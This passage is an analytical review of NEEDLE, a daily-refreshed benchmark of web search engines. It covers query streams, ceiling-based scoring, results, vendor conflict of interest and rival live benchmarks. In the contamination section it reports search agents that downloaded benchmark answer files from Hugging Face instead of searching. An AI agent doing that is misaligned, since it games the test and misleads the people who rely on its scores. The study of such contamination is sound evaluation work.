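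Even that figure measures something different from Gusev's 0.6. His raters scored individual samples on set criteria, and he compared scores sample by sample. *RP-Bench* compared the rankings of whole models, and its voters chose a favourite. It also tested mostly strong models from 2025 and 2026, whose average scores from the judge lay between 3.96 and 4.54 out of 5. It is harder to agree on which of two good replies is better than to agree that a good reply beats a broken one. As weaker models fall out of use, PingPong's judges will face more of these hard choices, and the 2024 ratings cannot show how well they would handle them.

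## NEEDLE: a search benchmark whose questions change every day

In August 2026, *NEEDLE*, by Gusev, Matthias Petri and Andrey Styskin, introduced a live benchmark for web search in which some queries change every hour and others every day. Regularly replacing the questions is a remedy for leaks that Gusev had passed over in PingPong. Petri and Styskin are his colleagues at Keenable, a company that sells web search to AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools, such as a search engine or a program that downloads files.

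### Three complaints about fixed questions

Developers can tune a system to questions they know, even indirectly. Gusev and colleagues cite Qwen3-Max-Instruct, which topped Epoch AI's leaderboard for the factual test SimpleQA Verified. Epoch AI flags that result as probably contaminated.

They also complain that an agent can look up the answers during the test. They show the record of one agent working on WideSearch, a benchmark for broad searches, that downloaded the answer file from Hugging Face instead of searching.

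A model may also know the answer already. BrowseComp's questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In one record from that benchmark, the model named the right album in its reasoning before running any search, so it could skip the work of finding it.

Gusev and colleagues add that search agents pull the answers from Hugging Face for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions. The figure comes from a study of three agents from one company, Perplexity, in May and June 2025. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that copies of the test were among these agents' sources for 3.36% to 3.44% of the questions. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's previews. The 3% therefore describes only Perplexity's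 agents at that time.

The leak had little effect on the total score. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak had added about half a point to the total score.

Han and colleagues looked only for Hugging Face addresses, which misses answers on forums and exam sites. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a judge model read what agents retrieved while answering questions from six medical benchmarks. One agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test that many websites have copied. In a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, it found the answers to 3 of 149 questions. The researchers estimated that finding answers this way raised scores by up to 4%.

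More than a single record supports the complaint about memory. In experiments for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without a search tool, given four attempts at each. When the agents searched, more than half of their queries started from the model's guesses rather than from anything they had read.

However, answer lookup and memory are problems with agents, and NEEDLE tests search engines. It sends each engine a ready-made query and scores the list of results. No model has to answer a question, so neither a model's memory nor an answer file could help, even if the queries never changed. New queries instead prevent developers from tuning an engine to known ones, though Gusev and colleagues do not document a case of that with a search engine.

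### Where the queries come from

NEEDLE has five streams of queries. The table follows a MarkTechPost article about the published code, which gmagazine reposted.

| Stream | Source of the queries | New queries | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | About 124 news feeds and Google Trends | Hourly | A judge model rates the results highly |
| Finance | Wikidata, a register of companies and US company filings | Daily | The known fact appears in the text of a top-five result |
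| Scholar | Papers on arXiv and Europe PMC | Daily | The results include the right paper |
| Rare entities | Public logs of searches by agents | Daily | A judge model rates the results highly |
| Legal | Opinions from 14 US federal courts and sections of federal regulations | Daily | The results include the right document |

The Scholar stream makes four kinds of query from a paper: a garbled title, a detail that appears only in the full text, a clue in plain language and a half-remembered description. An engine that stores only titles and summaries can answer the first kind but will usually fail on the second.

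News and rare-entity queries have no single right result, so a judge model rates each result from 0 to 4. It does not see which engine returned the result, and it reads only the title and up to 2,000 characters of the returned text, without opening the page.

NEEDLE combines these ratings into a score called nDCG@5, which covers the first five results and gives more weight to the higher places. In the usual formula, the weighted total is

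DCG@5 = Σ rating_i / log₂(i + 1)

where i is the place in the list. The five places then have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. Dividing by the total for an ideal list gives a score between 0 and 1. NEEDLE also takes points off for duplicate addresses.

### How the ceiling works

A score of 0.5 could mean that an engine did badly or that the web has little on the subject. NEEDLE therefore also reports a ceiling, the score of a hypothetical engine that keeps the best results found by any engine in the comparison.

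A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that this gives an engine no credit for finding something all the others miss. The reply was that each engine is part of the pool, so a useful find earns full credit.

An invented example with two engines supports the reply. Both engines initially rank the same page, rated 3, first. In second place, engine A has a page rated 2 and engine B has a different page rated 1. Engine A then finds a page rated 4 that engine B does not have, and ranks it first.

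| | Ratings, in order | Weighted total | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A, before | 3, 2 | 4.26 | 90% |
| Engine B, before | 3, 1 | 3.63 | 76% |
| Ceiling, before | 3, 2, 1 | 4.76 | 100% |
| Engine A, after | 4, 3, 2 | 6.89 | 94% |
| Engine B, after | 3, 1 | 3.63 | 50% |
| Ceiling, after | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7.32 | 100% |

The find raises both the ceiling and A's share of it. It also lowers B's share from 76% to 50%, although B's results have not changed. An engine's share can therefore fall because a competitor improved or a new engine joined the comparison. The ceiling also leaves out pages that no engine found, so even a score of 100% would not mean the search was complete.

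Another reader asked what happens if every engine returns rubbish. In that case the ceiling's raw score will be low, but the engines' shares of the ceiling won't reflect that.

### The published results

Gusev and colleagues published averages over seven days. Keenable reached 75% of the ceiling, Exa 74%, Perplexity 59% and Google 53%. The Google results came through Serper, a service that passes them on to programs. These figures describe only that period, since both the queries and the engines keep changing.

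The post gives no margin of error, and a one-point lead over Exa is too small to settle which engine is better. The ranking also differs between streams. According to gmagazine, in the week ending 28 August Exa led in finance with 0.910 to Keenable's 0.872 (the ceiling was 0.965). Keenable led in Scholar with 0.774 (the ceiling was 0.869).

Rare-entity queries were the hardest. Exa reached 55.7% of the ceiling, Keenable 47.0% and Bing 19.9%. Gusev and colleagues consider these queries the closest to what agents really search for, so by their reasoning Exa's nine-point lead on them may matter more to a buyer than Keenable's one-point lead overall.

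Gusev and colleagues argue that Google scored low because it has adapted to people, who like to click on videos. In their example, a query about a baseball player's torn meniscus returned mostly video pages, which are of little use to an agent that needs text. This explanation is reasonable, but part of the gap may come from short extracts rather than worse pages. The judge sees only the text an engine returns with each link, and Google writes that text to help people decide what to click.

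Keenable's clearest advantage was speed. Its fastest service had a median response time of 193 milliseconds, against 1,876 for Exa. NEEDLE sends one request at a time, which makes the times comparable. It does not test how the engines perform under the bursts of simultaneous requests that Gusev and colleagues describe as typical of agents.

### Shared mistakes as a sign of a shared index

The size of the pool matters less if several engines search the same index, or stored copy of the web. Gusev and colleagues looked for shared indexes by comparing the irrelevant pages that engines returned. Two good engines should often return the same relevant pages, but if their indexes were separate, repeated overlap among irrelevant pages would have no obvious cause.

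For the misspelled query "who is bloemendhal in football", two systems returned the same five wrong results, while other engines found footballers named Bloemendal. Across many queries, Brave's results overlapped by 89% with those of You and by 76% with those of Parallel. Keenable's results overlapped by between 2% and 8% with those of every other engine.

Overlaps as high as 89% are hard to explain without a common source. The football example is weaker evidence by itself, because one of the wrong results was a suburb in Sri Lanka whose name really is spelled Bloemendhal, and any engine that matches words literally might return it. Gusev and colleagues also describe a more decisive test that Google ran on Bing in 2011. Google planted false results for 100 made-up queries, which Bing could hardly have matched by coincidence, and some of them appeared on Bing weeks later.

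### A seller at the top of its own benchmark

Several readers on Hacker News distrusted the source. One asked whether this was an independent benchmark or a search company's blog post that ranked its own engine first. Another complained that the second half of the post was a pitch for Keenable. One reply conceded that fairness is hard and pointed to the open code. Another pointed to a page where anyone can browse the queries and judgments.

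Because the code is open, a competitor can run it to check whether Keenable miscounted, but the test could still favour Keenable by design. Gusev and colleagues modelled part of the queries on their own production traffic, which Keenable also builds its engine to serve. A company with different customers might have chosen other streams or weighted them differently.

The same question applies to Exa's own benchmark. *SOTA Search Over Academic Publications* (2026) reports that Exa found the right paper for 86.4% of queries, compared with 66.8% for Perplexity and 28.0% for Google Scholar. Exa's tests of this kind inspired NEEDLE's Scholar stream, where Keenable comes first.

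A third test of paper searches gave a very different result for Keenable. Keenable (2026), an automatically generated report on the company's own launch, lists an outside test of 300 queries in which its engine found 33.7% of the papers in its first ten results and Exa found 73.3%. The report gives no date for the test, and Keenable's engine was changing fast that summer, so the test may have been run before the engine improved. Keenable may also do better on NEEDLE's kind of query than on others.

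### What new queries do not prevent

A search engine's performance can change quickly. On the Scholar stream, Keenable's recall, the share of papers it found in its first ten results, was 10 percentage points below Google's on 9 July and 32.8 points above it on 18 August. Both engines received the same queries each day, so an easier set of papers is unlikely to explain the change.

Gusev and colleagues present this as the engine learning from use, without an "engineering push". But they also list engineering releases from the same half-year, including news coverage, a query syntax and better text extracts. Their chart cannot separate the effects of learning from those of the releases, or show whether Keenable got better at finding papers in general or only at the four kinds of query that NEEDLE makes from two known collections. A developer who wanted to do well could index those collections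 thoroughly and practise on homemade queries of the same kinds, much as one could practise with PingPong's public characters.

A reader on Hacker News asked whether developers could train on the benchmark. The reply was yes, since the judgments are public, but an engine would have to generalise to do well on the next day's queries. That is true, though generalising to the next day's NEEDLE queries is easier than generalising to everything agents search for. A fair check would use papers from other collections and kinds of query that Keenable had not seen.

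The rare-entity stream has less protection than the others. Its queries are new samples from logs that anyone can download, so a developer could prepare for all of them in advance.

The judge model is a further weakness in the News and rare-entity streams, because it both selects the results for the ceiling and scores the engines against it. If it overrates pages that repeat the words of the query, those pages enter the ceiling and an engine that returns them gets a high share, but readers would not be able to detect the error from the final figures. Even random errors raise the ceiling, because the judge is choosing among results from 15 search services, just as a company can look better on Chatbot Arena by picking the best of many private scores. This makes the engines look further from the ceiling than they are.

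A second judge could score the engines against a ceiling the first one built, for the same reason that PingPong uses two judges. People could also rate a sample of the results. Gusev did this for PingPong, but he and his colleagues report no such ratings in the NEEDLE post.

### Earlier live benchmarks, and the opposite approach

Gusev and colleagues' claim that "no live benchmark for web search exists" is wrong as written. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) had already introduced *LiveNewsBench* in February 2026, with questions about recent news that they promised to renew every quarter. *LiveBrowseComp* followed in May, with 335 questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days, and *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) in June, with 800 questions generated automatically from the live web.

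A narrower claim would be easier to defend. NEEDLE compares search engines, while these three benchmarks mainly test how well models search. NEEDLE also renews its queries far more often.

*LiveNewsBench* supports the case for fresh questions. Without internet access, seven leading models answered between 10% and 21.5% of its questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5%, compared with 74.3% on FreshQA, an older benchmark whose questions stay the same while some of the answers change. Models can still guess the answers to some fresh questions, though. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, many correctly inferred that it was the CIA.

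In the same study, Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models the same search engine, and accuracy ranged from 11.0% to 84.5%, a difference between models that NEEDLE doesn't measure. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, agents used supporting evidence less than a third of the time after a search had found it. A search engine can therefore rise in NEEDLE's rankings without noticeably improving the answers of the agents that use it.

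BrowseComp-Plus does the opposite and uses a fixed document collection. Every system searches the same documents, which are labelled to show which ones support the answer to each question. Researchers can then change one part and keep the rest constant. *LiveBrowseComp* removed all the supporting documents, and the model that had answered 44.5% of questions from memory answered only 8.0% when it searched the rest. Nobody could run that experiment on the live web. But models can memorise the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, and a fixed collection can't be used to compare the indexes of commercial search engines, which is the purpose of NEEDLE.

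*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses fixed questions whose answers change. The questions are about finance, such as a company's latest figures, and a program looks up the correct answers again every day. Over three days, 70% of the answers changed. Researchers can therefore follow one question over time, which NEEDLE's changing queries do not allow. The judge model comes from a family that has no models on the leaderboard.
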